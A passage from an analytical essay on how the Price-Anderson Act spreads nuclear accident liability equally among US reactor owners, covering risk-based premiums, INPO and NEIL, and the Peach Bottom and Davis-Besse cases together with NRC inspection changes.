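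In proportion to risk, reactor *i* would pay *p*(*i*) / ( *p*(1) + … + *p*(95) ) of each bill. The total bill is 95 × *C*, and it falls due with a yearly chance equal to that same sum of probabilities, so the sum cancels and leaves an expected cost of

95 × *C* × *p*(*i*)

Each owner would then bear the whole expected loss that its reactor adds to the pool, although most of its payments would be for accidents at other reactors.

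But the badly run reactor's share of an accident that exhausted the layer would be about $1.5 billion, which its owner would need 61 years to pay at today's yearly limit. Congress set limits on the charge so that weaker utilities could afford it, and those limits also prevent it from varying much with risk.

Collecting the difference in advance would avoid this. The owner of the badly run reactor could pay a yearly fee of about $739,000, equal to the cross-subsidy, and then owe an equal share after an accident. In effect, the flat $30,000 fee would become one based on risk. The owner's incentive would be the same, provided the fee fell with the reactor's risk. The pool could pay the money to the owners of safer reactors or keep it in reserve.

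The pool could also base shares on the primary premiums, which ANI already sets. NEIL does something like this for damage to members' own plants. It may charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. For liability, the pool would have to remove ANI's discount for extra reactors at a site, which exists only because those reactors share a policy limit. Shares would then depend mainly on size and location, and only partly on how well each owner runs its plant.

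### The economic case for and against

Economists usually favour risk-based premiums because such premiums charge people for the danger they create before anyone is hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists them among insurers' tools against moral hazard, along with leaving part of the loss with the customer, monitoring the customer's conduct, making cover conditional on good practice, and refusing to insure. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts prevent more harm than the cover encourages.

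The secondary layer makes little use of these tools. The pool cannot turn away a bad operator, because the statute requires the cover to be available to all licensees of large reactors and mandatory for them. ANI's inspections for the primary layer help, because ANI would also pay the first $500 million of a $10 billion accident. But ANI loses the same $500 million whether the damage stops at $1 billion or reaches $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference.

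The pool looks less harmful compared with a realistic alternative. Without it, a company would probably buy what insurance it could and risk its remaining assets. Suppose an owner has $2 billion left after losing its plant, and an accident large enough to exhaust the layer would take all of it. At the odds used above, the owner's expected loss from such an accident at its own reactor is about $10,500 a year, compared with $870 under the equal charge. The pool weakens the incentive to prevent accidents by a factor of twelve, but that incentive would be small even without the pool, and victims would then have $2 billion to claim instead of nearly $16 billion.

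The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that nuclear investors should face the full consequences of their decisions. The liability cap was then about $88 million per reactor. Lifting it would not be enough, because as long as the industry split every loss equally, investors in a single reactor would still bear about 1 percent of the damage their own plant caused.

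The best argument for equal shares is that owners can agree to them without agreeing on how likely an accident is. Insurers need some estimate of the risk to set a price, but companies that think they are roughly alike can promise to split a loss without one. This argument was stronger when the industry was new, and it weakens once some owners know, or could find out, that others run their plants worse.

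Ratings can also backfire. If an incident report could cost a plant's owner hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, owners would have some reason to report less and dispute more, which could damage the records the ratings depend on. A high charge might also take money from the plants that most need repairs, particularly if plants with poor records also have weak finances. These are good reasons to keep the differences in premiums moderate and to base them on independent inspections, but not to eliminate them. ANI has rated operating history for the primary layer without either problem becoming an obvious obstacle.

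Equal shares do give every owner a reason to care how the others behave. On the odds above, each of the 94 other owners would save about $7,900 a year if the badly run reactor's risk fell to the ordinary level. No owner would pay for an inspection out of that saving, but their combined saving of $739,000 a year might pay for quite a good one. The equal charge gives them no means of acting on this common interest, so they would need some organisation to do the inspecting.

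### The subsidy from the liability cap

Economists studying Price-Anderson have mostly examined what the liability cap transfers from the public to reactor owners as a group, rather than the cross-subsidy between reactors.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to estimate how much reactors benefit from the cap on liability. They fitted a log-logistic distribution, which gives some probability to extremely large losses, to the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely the worst accident was. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the limit was $560 million. A Daily Kos post gives their estimate after the 1988 amendments as $22 million.

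In a 1998 comment on Dubin and Rothwell's paper, also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million estimate to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, gives a figure of $2.3 million.

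Other estimates differ more widely. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, cites a US Energy Information Administration finding of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars. That is about $28 million for each of the 110 or so reactors then running, close enough to Dubin and Rothwell's figure that it may be based on their work and repeat its error. NIRS also cites a 1975 General Accounting Office estimate, based on the likely cost of extra insurance, of between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars.

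The odds used in this section offer a rough check on the published subsidy estimates. If a reactor has about a 1 in 190,000 chance each year of an accident that exceeds the cap, a subsidy of $22 million would imply average damage of about $4 trillion above the cap. Even $2.3 million would imply about $440 billion, roughly twice the American Nuclear Society's figure for Fukushima. If the average such accident did $50 billion of damage, the subsidy would be about $177,000. Either these odds are too low or the published estimates put a lot of weight on accidents far worse than any so far. With so little data, it is hard to say which.

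The dispute over whether the Act subsidizes reactor owners is partly about definitions. Atomic Insights quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the Act has involved "no direct subsidy", while NIRS quotes the NRC's 1983 statement to Congress that "the subsidy is real". Both can be true, because the government has not paid reactor owners for accident damage above the cap but has relieved them of a cost they might otherwise have to bear.

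The cap also benefits riskier reactors more than the average reactor. A reactor with ten times the usual risk gets ten times the benefit, which in the $50 billion example would be worth about $1.8 million a year to its owner, in addition to the $739,000 from other owners. Raising the cap on each reactor's charge would reduce what the public contributes, but if the shares stayed equal, careful owners would pay more for careless ones. Doubling that cap from $166 million would double the cross-subsidy to about $1.5 million a year.

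## Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the owners of US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade each other's plants. Some writers credit the Price-Anderson Act, though the timing fits this explanation poorly and the sums involved were small. They argue that because every owner shares the cost of every other owner's accident, careful owners had good reason to police careless ones. If they are right, the equal charge does more for safety than its effect on any one owner's costs would suggest.

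### What the accident cost

Liability insurers paid $71 million for Three Mile Island, including $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses. Arceneaux and colleagues put the cost of cleaning up the plant at about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid. The cleanup took about 12 years, and the Price-Anderson Act covered none of it.

Arceneaux and colleagues put the primary layer at $160 million for 1979 in their summary, but their table shows $140 million from 1977, rising to $160 million under a rule on page 20632 of the 1979 Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The Register's pages are numbered continuously through the year, which puts that page in early April. The accident began on March 28, so the limit that day was probably still $140 million.

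No reactor accident has reached the secondary layer. Its master policy, reproduced in the eCFR, took effect on August 1, 1977, when the primary layer already stood at $140 million. Three Mile Island, the worst accident since then, cost the liability insurers half that much, so the other owners paid nothing towards the claims.

### Shared liability before INPO

The owners had been insuring one another for about 20 months when the accident happened, and there is little sign that they monitored one another's safety in that time. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and dislikes how the US regulates it, describes a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio about 18 months before Three Mile Island, which would be within weeks of the master policy taking effect. The failure was essentially the same, a safety valve that stuck open, but the shift supervisor worked out what was wrong and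 prevented any damage to the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who could have stopped their own accident by isolating the valve.

Companies with a stake in each other's accidents should want to share this sort of information, but the industry was fragmented. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, officials say that before the accident each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quoted the book in 2011, when it studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

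The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island under John Kemeny wanted strict standards from the regulator and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later. In 2010 INPO's head, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, said the accident had exposed weaknesses in operational standards, training, emergency response and the sharing of experience.

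The utilities founded their mutual insurer, NEIL, in 1980, at first to cover the cost of replacement power while a damaged plant stood idle.

### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The National Commission describes INPO as it worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came for that one inspection from companies other than the one under review.

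An inspection team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, a week writing its report and perhaps another week going over it with INPO's president. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, engineering, training and how managers dealt with problems. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its reports did not follow a checklist.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1 and another 40 to 50 percent a 2. The remaining 10 to 15 percent, or seven to ten sites, received a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

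INPO kept the grades from the public, but at a yearly conference its president took the industry's 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. A vice president at the power company NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their results and their plans to improve.

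INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes and so does less inspection itself. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that INPO also reviews corporate performance, which the NRC usually doesn't.

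Utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. ANI charged a site with one reactor a similar amount for the policy that preceded its $500 million one. This supports Devanney's remark that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium.

### How NEIL uses the grades

NEIL expects its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. According to the National Commission, no utility had ever tried this, and if one had, NEIL's board would soon have discussed ending that utility's coverage. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but utilities have little practical choice because the NRC requires licensees to carry property insurance and only NEIL now sells it to them.

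NEIL also charges sites with top INPO grades lower premiums than sites with poor ones, though the National Commission doesn't give the size of the difference. Premiums matter twice, because NEIL can call for more money after large losses and bases each member's call on its premium. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the NRC the 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. The policy sets out the call *R* on member *i* as

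*R*(*i*) = *k* × ( *p*(*i*) + *a*(*i*) )

Here *p* is the member's yearly premium, *a* is any surcharge for breaking NEIL's safety rules, and *k* is a multiple that NEIL's board chooses, up to 10. South Texas paid a premium of $4,785,000, so it could owe up to $47.85 million. If losses required a multiple of 2, it would owe $9.57 million, while a member with a $4 million premium would owe $8 million.

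The surcharge has less effect in a very bad year because the policy caps the total call at ten times the basic premium. A member that had broken the rules would pay extra in a moderate call but not in a full one.

South Texas's obligation to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) has grown since 2001, when the plant paid a premium of $1.32 million and could owe five times that, or $6.6 million, under NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001). In 2014 it could owe the secondary layer $242.5 million before any surcharge, whatever its grades. The same companies therefore adjust their obligations to NEIL for risk but split the larger obligation to the secondary layer equally.

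| | Secondary layer | NEIL's call on members |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Harm to the public above the primary layer | Damage to members' own plants |
| What decides an owner's share | Number of reactors | Yearly premium, which reflects INPO grades |
| What happens if an owner breaks safety rules | Share stays the same | NEIL may add a surcharge, raise the deductible or suspend cover |
| Whether the pool can drop a bad operator | No | Yes, with 60 days' notice |

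The comparison is limited because a NEIL premium also depends on a plant's value and location, so a member with a high premium may simply own expensive equipment. NEIL has also never had to call for retrospective premiums, according to AM Best's comments in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. Still, the utilities agreed to unequal shares, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that they could only ever agree to equal ones.

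### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania that Philadelphia Electric ran. The fullest account is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board. The company's chief operating officer forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule. Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it a 5. At the meeting that followed, management was so defensive that Pate sent Everett a special letter about it. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor's power, Pate met privately with Everett and Austin. That autumn INPO saw some improvement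 and changed the plant's grade from a 5 to a 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) states that the NRC had received information that month that control room operators slept on duty and sometimes left the area unattended. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. According to Pate, however, the NRC was told by six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers first told management what they saw and went to the NRC when that failed.

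INPO had known for more than two years that Peach Bottom was badly run, but its inspectors seem to have missed the operators sleeping on duty. The reactors ran for more than a year after INPO gave them a grade of 5, although the National Commission writes that this grade triggers a shutdown.

The order gave INPO much more influence. At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The panel and INPO both concluded that the trouble started at headquarters, while the company kept blaming the plant. In September 1987 INPO inspected again and moved Peach Bottom's rating back to 5. At a meeting the next month, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

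In December, after some resistance from Austin, INPO read the company's interviews with staff. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that the plant manager, shift superintendents and operators had lost their posts, but that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable.

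Pate asked Philadelphia Electric to send the letter to the NRC's leaders, Peach Bottom's other owners and NEIL. NEIL already had an arrangement from November 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's reactors, but Pate doesn't mention anything NEIL did with them. Several top executives then lost their jobs, according to the National Commission. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette had replaced Everett as chief executive by September.

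INPO diagnosed the problem early and correctly, but for two years it could not make the company act. Its criticism became hard to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant and could refuse to let it reopen. The shutdown was also expensive. At the electricity price assumed earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor idle from March 1987 to September 1988 would lose about $500 million in sales, dozens of times the $5 million retrospective premium even after adjusting for inflation.

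### Did shared liability create INPO?

Devanney thinks Three Mile Island made the owners realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into each other's insurers, in a "suicide pact", and that they founded INPO in response. This theory is reasonable, because people often ignore an obligation until something happens that could trigger it. That might explain why the owners did so little between 1977 and 1979.

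But the obligation was very small. An owner could lose at most $5 million per reactor through the secondary layer, at a time when cleaning up a single plant was on course to cost nearly $1 billion. When INPO used its power most forcefully, in January 1988, inflation had reduced the charge to its lowest real value, less than half of what it had been worth in 1975. Congress did not raise it until later that year.

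INPO would be a poor investment even now if the secondary layer were all the owners had at stake. At the odds used earlier, the layer costs the owners a combined average of about $8 million a year, or $79 million under the most pessimistic of those assumptions. INPO cost $99 million in 2010, and no inspector could remove the whole risk.

The owners had larger losses to fear. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, writes that the utilities built INPO on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, and cites Germany's decision to give up nuclear power after Fukushima. An executive told Claims Journal that after Three Mile Island the industry knew that "we sink or swim together". A frightened public or a stricter regulator could close reactors that had nothing to do with the accident. The owners would have shared that danger even without the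 Price-Anderson Act.

Routine savings probably matter too. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If INPO's advice prevents one such shutdown per reactor every ten years, the savings roughly cover its cost.

None of this proves what the founders intended, and the charge may influence companies more now than it did in 1979. Today a company with twenty reactors could owe $3.3 billion for someone else's accident, a sum large enough to concern any chief executive. Devanney also complains that the big utilities control INPO. If so, the companies with the most to lose from the secondary layer have the most say over inspections, as the theory would predict.

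In theory, equal shares also have the advantage of giving owners a financial reason to police one another. If each owner instead paid exactly in proportion to its own reactor's risk, its payments to the pool would not fall when a badly run reactor elsewhere improved.

A cruder adjustment, such as doubling a badly run reactor's share and raising its cap to match, would still let the other owners save as much as they do under equal shares when that reactor improved. NEIL combines the two incentives in this way. Its members pay for each other's losses, so they care about each other's plants, but members with poor grades pay more. Unlike the secondary layer, NEIL can also demand repairs and withdraw its cover. NEIL's mutual insurance, rather than that layer, has probably helped to keep utilities in INPO.

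### Has peer inspection made plants safer?

US reactors run better than they did in the early 1980s. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the typical plant's output had risen from 63 percent of its maximum to more than 91 percent by about 2007. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from six a year to none at most plants, and workers' collective radiation dose fell by a factor of seven. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the extra output alone would be worth about $98 million a year at the price assumed earlier.

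It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Devanney, who rates INPO far above the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants. Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare with its members. They also can't check whether INPO's grades predict trouble, because INPO keeps them secret.

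Camacho mentions one attempt to measure the effect, a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's influence on US nuclear plants. The study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful evidence about reliability, and a plant with few unexpected shutdowns is probably better run. But the result comes from a model, and it doesn't measure the likelihood of a severe accident.

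The US has not had another accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began. This record, which INPO's supporters often cite, is limited evidence of safety because a less safe industry could have matched it with moderate luck. If the fleet's yearly chance of core damage had been 0.005 throughout, the chance of 47 years without an accident would be 79 percent. If the yearly chance had been four times higher, the chance of 47 years without an accident would still be 39 percent.

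Some critics doubt INPO's independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Devanney would have the inspectors report to insurers, who lose money when an inspection misses something. Peach Bottom offers some support for both complaints. INPO was blunt with the company from the start, but it dealt mainly with the executives who were the problem and did not brief the board's committee until 1987.

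The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, does not share these doubts. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans to reduce the NRC's own inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture is strong. This inference from the history is risky because INPO's record comes almost entirely from years when it was backed by a regulator that could close plants, and at Peach Bottom that power finally made the company act.

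Some new reactor companies may soon operate without INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. If some of these companies stay out, researchers will finally be able to compare plants inside and outside INPO, but only roughly, because the new reactors will differ so much from the old ones.

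## Davis-Besse and the regulator's response to a poor operating record

In autumn 2001, fourteen years after it closed Peach Bottom, the NRC drafted an order to close another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. It then compromised with the owner, FirstEnergy, and let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. A few weeks after the shutdown, workers found a hole in the reactor's steel lid. The repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, but its obligation to the secondary layer stayed the same as every other owner's.

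### A hole in the reactor's lid

The lid, or vessel head, is a six-inch-thick, 80-ton steel cap that holds in the hot, pressurised water around the fuel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, tubes that pass through the lid had cracked, and over at least four years the leaking acid had corroded a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid.

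At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick held the water in. The lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The plant had shown signs of trouble since 1998. It normally leaked about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute from unidentified sources. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the leak rate remained between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. Staff cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which had seldom been necessary before. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times.

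In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. Shutting down on December 31 instead of February 16 could have cost it as much as $26 million in replacement power, at the daily rate it paid during its 2000 refuelling.

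FirstEnergy supported its request with false information. The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), a penalty letter to the company, states that FirstEnergy recorded cleaning and inspecting the whole lid in 2000 but had done only part of it. The NRC wrote that it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that the company later admitted prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency.

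### What the owner paid

The plant stayed shut for two years. The table lists the main costs, including about $60 million that a routine refuelling would have cost anyway.

| Item | Cost to FirstEnergy |
|---|---|
| Operations, maintenance and capital projects, including $47 million for a new lid | $293 million |
| Replacement electricity | $348 million |
| Settlement with the Justice Department | $28 million |
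| NRC fine | $5.45 million |
| Change in its share of the secondary layer | none |

The $5.45 million fine was the largest the agency had ever proposed, according to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The law would have allowed about $75 million for the main violation alone, at up to $120,000 for each day the reactor ran with the leak. The NRC chose $5 million for that violation, partly because the shutdown had already cost FirstEnergy so much. FirstEnergy paid the fine in full. Under its settlement with the Justice Department, it could not pass the $28 million on to its customers.

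The NRC also set up a special panel to oversee the plant and required FirstEnergy to replace the lid, correct the programmes that had failed, and show that its managers were ready to run the reactor again. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004.

None of this affected what FirstEnergy could be charged under the secondary layer. In 2003, while Davis-Besse was shut, an inflation adjustment raised the maximum charge to $95.8 million for every reactor in the pool. If the lining had burst and caused a very large release, FirstEnergy would have owed the same amount for Davis-Besse as other owners owed for each of their reactors.

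An example using today's pool shows the rough size of the cross-subsidy. Suppose corrosion gives one reactor a 1 in 200 chance of core damage in a year (an assumed figure), and one in ten such accidents exhausts the secondary layer, as in the earlier calculations. That reactor would add about $7.9 million to the pool's expected losses that year, as much as the whole fleet normally does. A company that owned only that reactor would bear about $83,000 of this, and the other owners would bear the rest.

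With an accurate risk-based premium, the owner would have paid the full $7.9 million, or about nine days of sales for a reactor of Davis-Besse's size at the electricity price assumed earlier. But setting that premium would have required knowing about the corrosion.

### How the NRC grades a plant

The NRC adopted its current grading system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000, when Davis-Besse's lid was probably already corroding. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, explains that the agency wanted a more objective system than its previous one, which had a reputation for inconsistency.

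Owners report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly and how much coolant it leaks. The NRC gives each indicator a colour. It also carries out baseline inspections at every plant, with at least two resident inspectors who work there full time and specialists who visit from regional offices. These inspections cover events that could start an accident, the safety systems that would respond, the barriers that contain radioactive material, emergency planning, radiation doses to workers and the public, and security.

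When inspectors find that an owner has fallen short, they decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, they assess how much it affected safety and give the finding a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious problems. The NRC then combines the colours of the findings and indicators in a table called the action matrix, which determines how closely it will watch the plant. In simplified form, the matrix has five columns.

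| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results | Baseline inspections only |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Checks that the owner has found and fixed the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | A yellow result, or several white ones in related areas | Inspects more broadly, including whether the same causes affect other parts of the plant |
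| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded performance | A red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant, and may order changes |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the owner to run the plant safely | Keeps the plant shut |

The matrix gives owners a strong reason to avoid the later columns, because the problems that put a plant there are expensive to fix and the NRC may close the plant. It does much less to separate good plants from mediocre ones, since a plant that barely earns green results is in Column 1 and gets the same baseline inspections as one that earns them easily. ANI's premiums for the primary layer and NEIL's use of INPO grades can reward smaller differences in performance.

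### Why Davis-Besse stayed green

Davis-Besse received only green results from April 2000 until workers found the hole. The NRC gave it a red finding in 2003, more than a year after the plant shut down.

The problem lay partly in the grades' dependence on thresholds. The plant's licence allowed one gallon a minute of unidentified leakage, so leakage at three or four times its old rate still looked acceptable. Inspectors had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust in earlier reports, but the new process limited their reports to problems that were more than minor. After it took effect, the NRC mentioned none of these signs in its assessments of Davis-Besse.

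The inspectors also lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant. The regional inspector who oversaw that year's refuelling did not know about the NRC's warnings on boric acid, although the agency issued only a handful of such notices a year.

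GAO found that the NRC asked fewer questions and inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The regional office was busy with plants it thought were in worse condition, and for long periods it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. Focusing scarce inspectors on the plants that seem worst is reasonable if the assessments are accurate, but at Davis-Besse a mistaken assessment reduced the chance that anyone would correct it.

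The NRC objected that GAO's draft was unbalanced and that regulators have to rely heavily on what licensees tell them. This reliance is a fair defence of the decision in late 2001, when FirstEnergy was misleading the agency. It is less convincing for the earlier years, because inspectors already knew about the high leak rate and the clogged filters. GAO also found that the NRC's own risk estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepts, and GAO's consultants thought that estimate was too low.

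### What a poor record adds to the NRC's fees

A poor record does raise an owner's regulatory charges. The NRC bills by the hour for inspections, including those that respond to an incident or follow up earlier failings. The NRC (2026) set the rate at $337 an hour for fiscal 2026. If a poor record brought 1,000 extra hours of inspection, the owner would owe another $337,000, about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in eight and a half hours at the price assumed earlier.

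Most of what owners pay the NRC doesn't depend on their operating record. The agency has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, so it divides the reactor regulation costs it can't bill by the hour equally among operating reactors. For fiscal 2026, it split $527.6 million among 95 reactors, including the reopened Palisades plant, at $5.554 million each. A further flat fee of $325,000 covers spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

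The NRC expected to collect another $158.6 million from this group in hourly charges, which also cover work such as licence reviews. The flat fee therefore makes up about 77 percent of the combined total, and it is the same for a reactor whether it is run well or badly. It also pays for research that problems at one plant may have made more urgent. The 2026 fee rule lists tests of water stress corrosion cracking, the kind that damaged Davis-Besse's tubes, among the reasons for a larger budget.

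Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, expected hourly charges fell by about $15 million and the flat fee rose by 4.4 percent. The NRC attributes the fall mainly to faster licence renewals, a completed design review and a government shutdown. Fewer inspections could also shift charges from the hourly rate to the flat fee, unless the agency cuts its budget as well.

### Fewer inspections in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has recently made the largest changes to its oversight process since the process began. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the agency to make oversight more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the average. In February 2026, the agency's staff proposed further cuts that would reduce baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours a year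 to 1,245. Security inspections would fall by 48 percent and emergency planning inspections by 56 percent.

The commissioners approved the plan in March, with changes set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted to merge the separate team inspection of how owners find and correct problems into other work. The commissioners kept it, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also scheduled a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of annually, as the staff had proposed. This averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old programme.

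The case for these cuts is that plants have improved. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. The average yearly number of white, yellow and red findings has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, says in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that inspectors will still spend over 1,200 hours a year at plants, and more where performance warrants it.

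These are good reasons to think the average plant needs less inspection than it did in 2000, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors will notice the next plant that needs more, because Davis-Besse's all-green record would have made the fleet look safer until the day the plant shut.

The staff paper acknowledges that without large teams the NRC may miss some hidden problems and take longer to spot early signs of decline. The NRC's *Inservice Inspection Activities* (2023) shows that its baseline programme already included checks for boric acid corrosion, the type of damage that occurred at Davis-Besse. The new plan keeps these checks but reduces the hours spent on them.

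The NRC also narrowed its definition of a "more than minor" problem. For safety systems and barriers, inspectors will generally need to find an actual effect on performance. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working will count as minor and will usually not appear in a public report, though the owner must still correct it. A rising leak rate within the legal limit might well count as minor. The staff paper mentions a formal dissent about the new definition, but the agency has not published the dissent. The paper's sign-off sheet shows one non-concurrence, by an official from Region III, the office that oversaw Davis-Besse.

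Other changes are still under way. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their security, while the NRC watches. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules for existing and new reactors. The commissioners have told staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, and may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. The main review of the new inspection programme is due in December 2028.

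### Solvency, not conduct

The NRC's role in the secondary layer is to check that each licensee could pay its retrospective premiums. A licensee must show this every year, and can do so with a bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow, or certified accounts that show enough cash. The agency can also approve other guarantees.

If an owner defaults after an accident, the NRC may use public money to cover whatever ANI's advances don't, and can secure the debt against the owner's plant and revenue. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, doesn't require the other owners to repay that money through their premiums, so taxpayers could bear the loss if the defaulting company had nothing left.

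Automatic loss of its licence is a severe threat to an owner that defaults, but carrying it out could make the debt harder to recover. An owner that defaults because of an accident elsewhere may still have a working reactor, and closing it would end the income that could repay the debt. The threat would probably work best on a company that could pay but preferred not to.

None of these checks measures how well a company runs its reactor. Poor operation affects their results only if it uses up the owner's cash, as a two-year shutdown might.

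The NRC almost certainly could not charge a badly run reactor more under current law. The hardship rule only delays payment, and no owner can be charged more than its pro rata share of the claims.

The NRC would need a new law to base the premium on safety records. The Act doesn't define "pro rata", so a lawyer might argue that it means in proportion to risk. But the Act also refers to a "standard" premium for each reactor, and Congress removed the NRC's power to consider hazard when setting it. The same section still lets the agency consider hazard when it sets the insurance requirements of some smaller facilities, so Congress evidently knew how to write such a rule.

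### Can regulation replace risk-based premiums?

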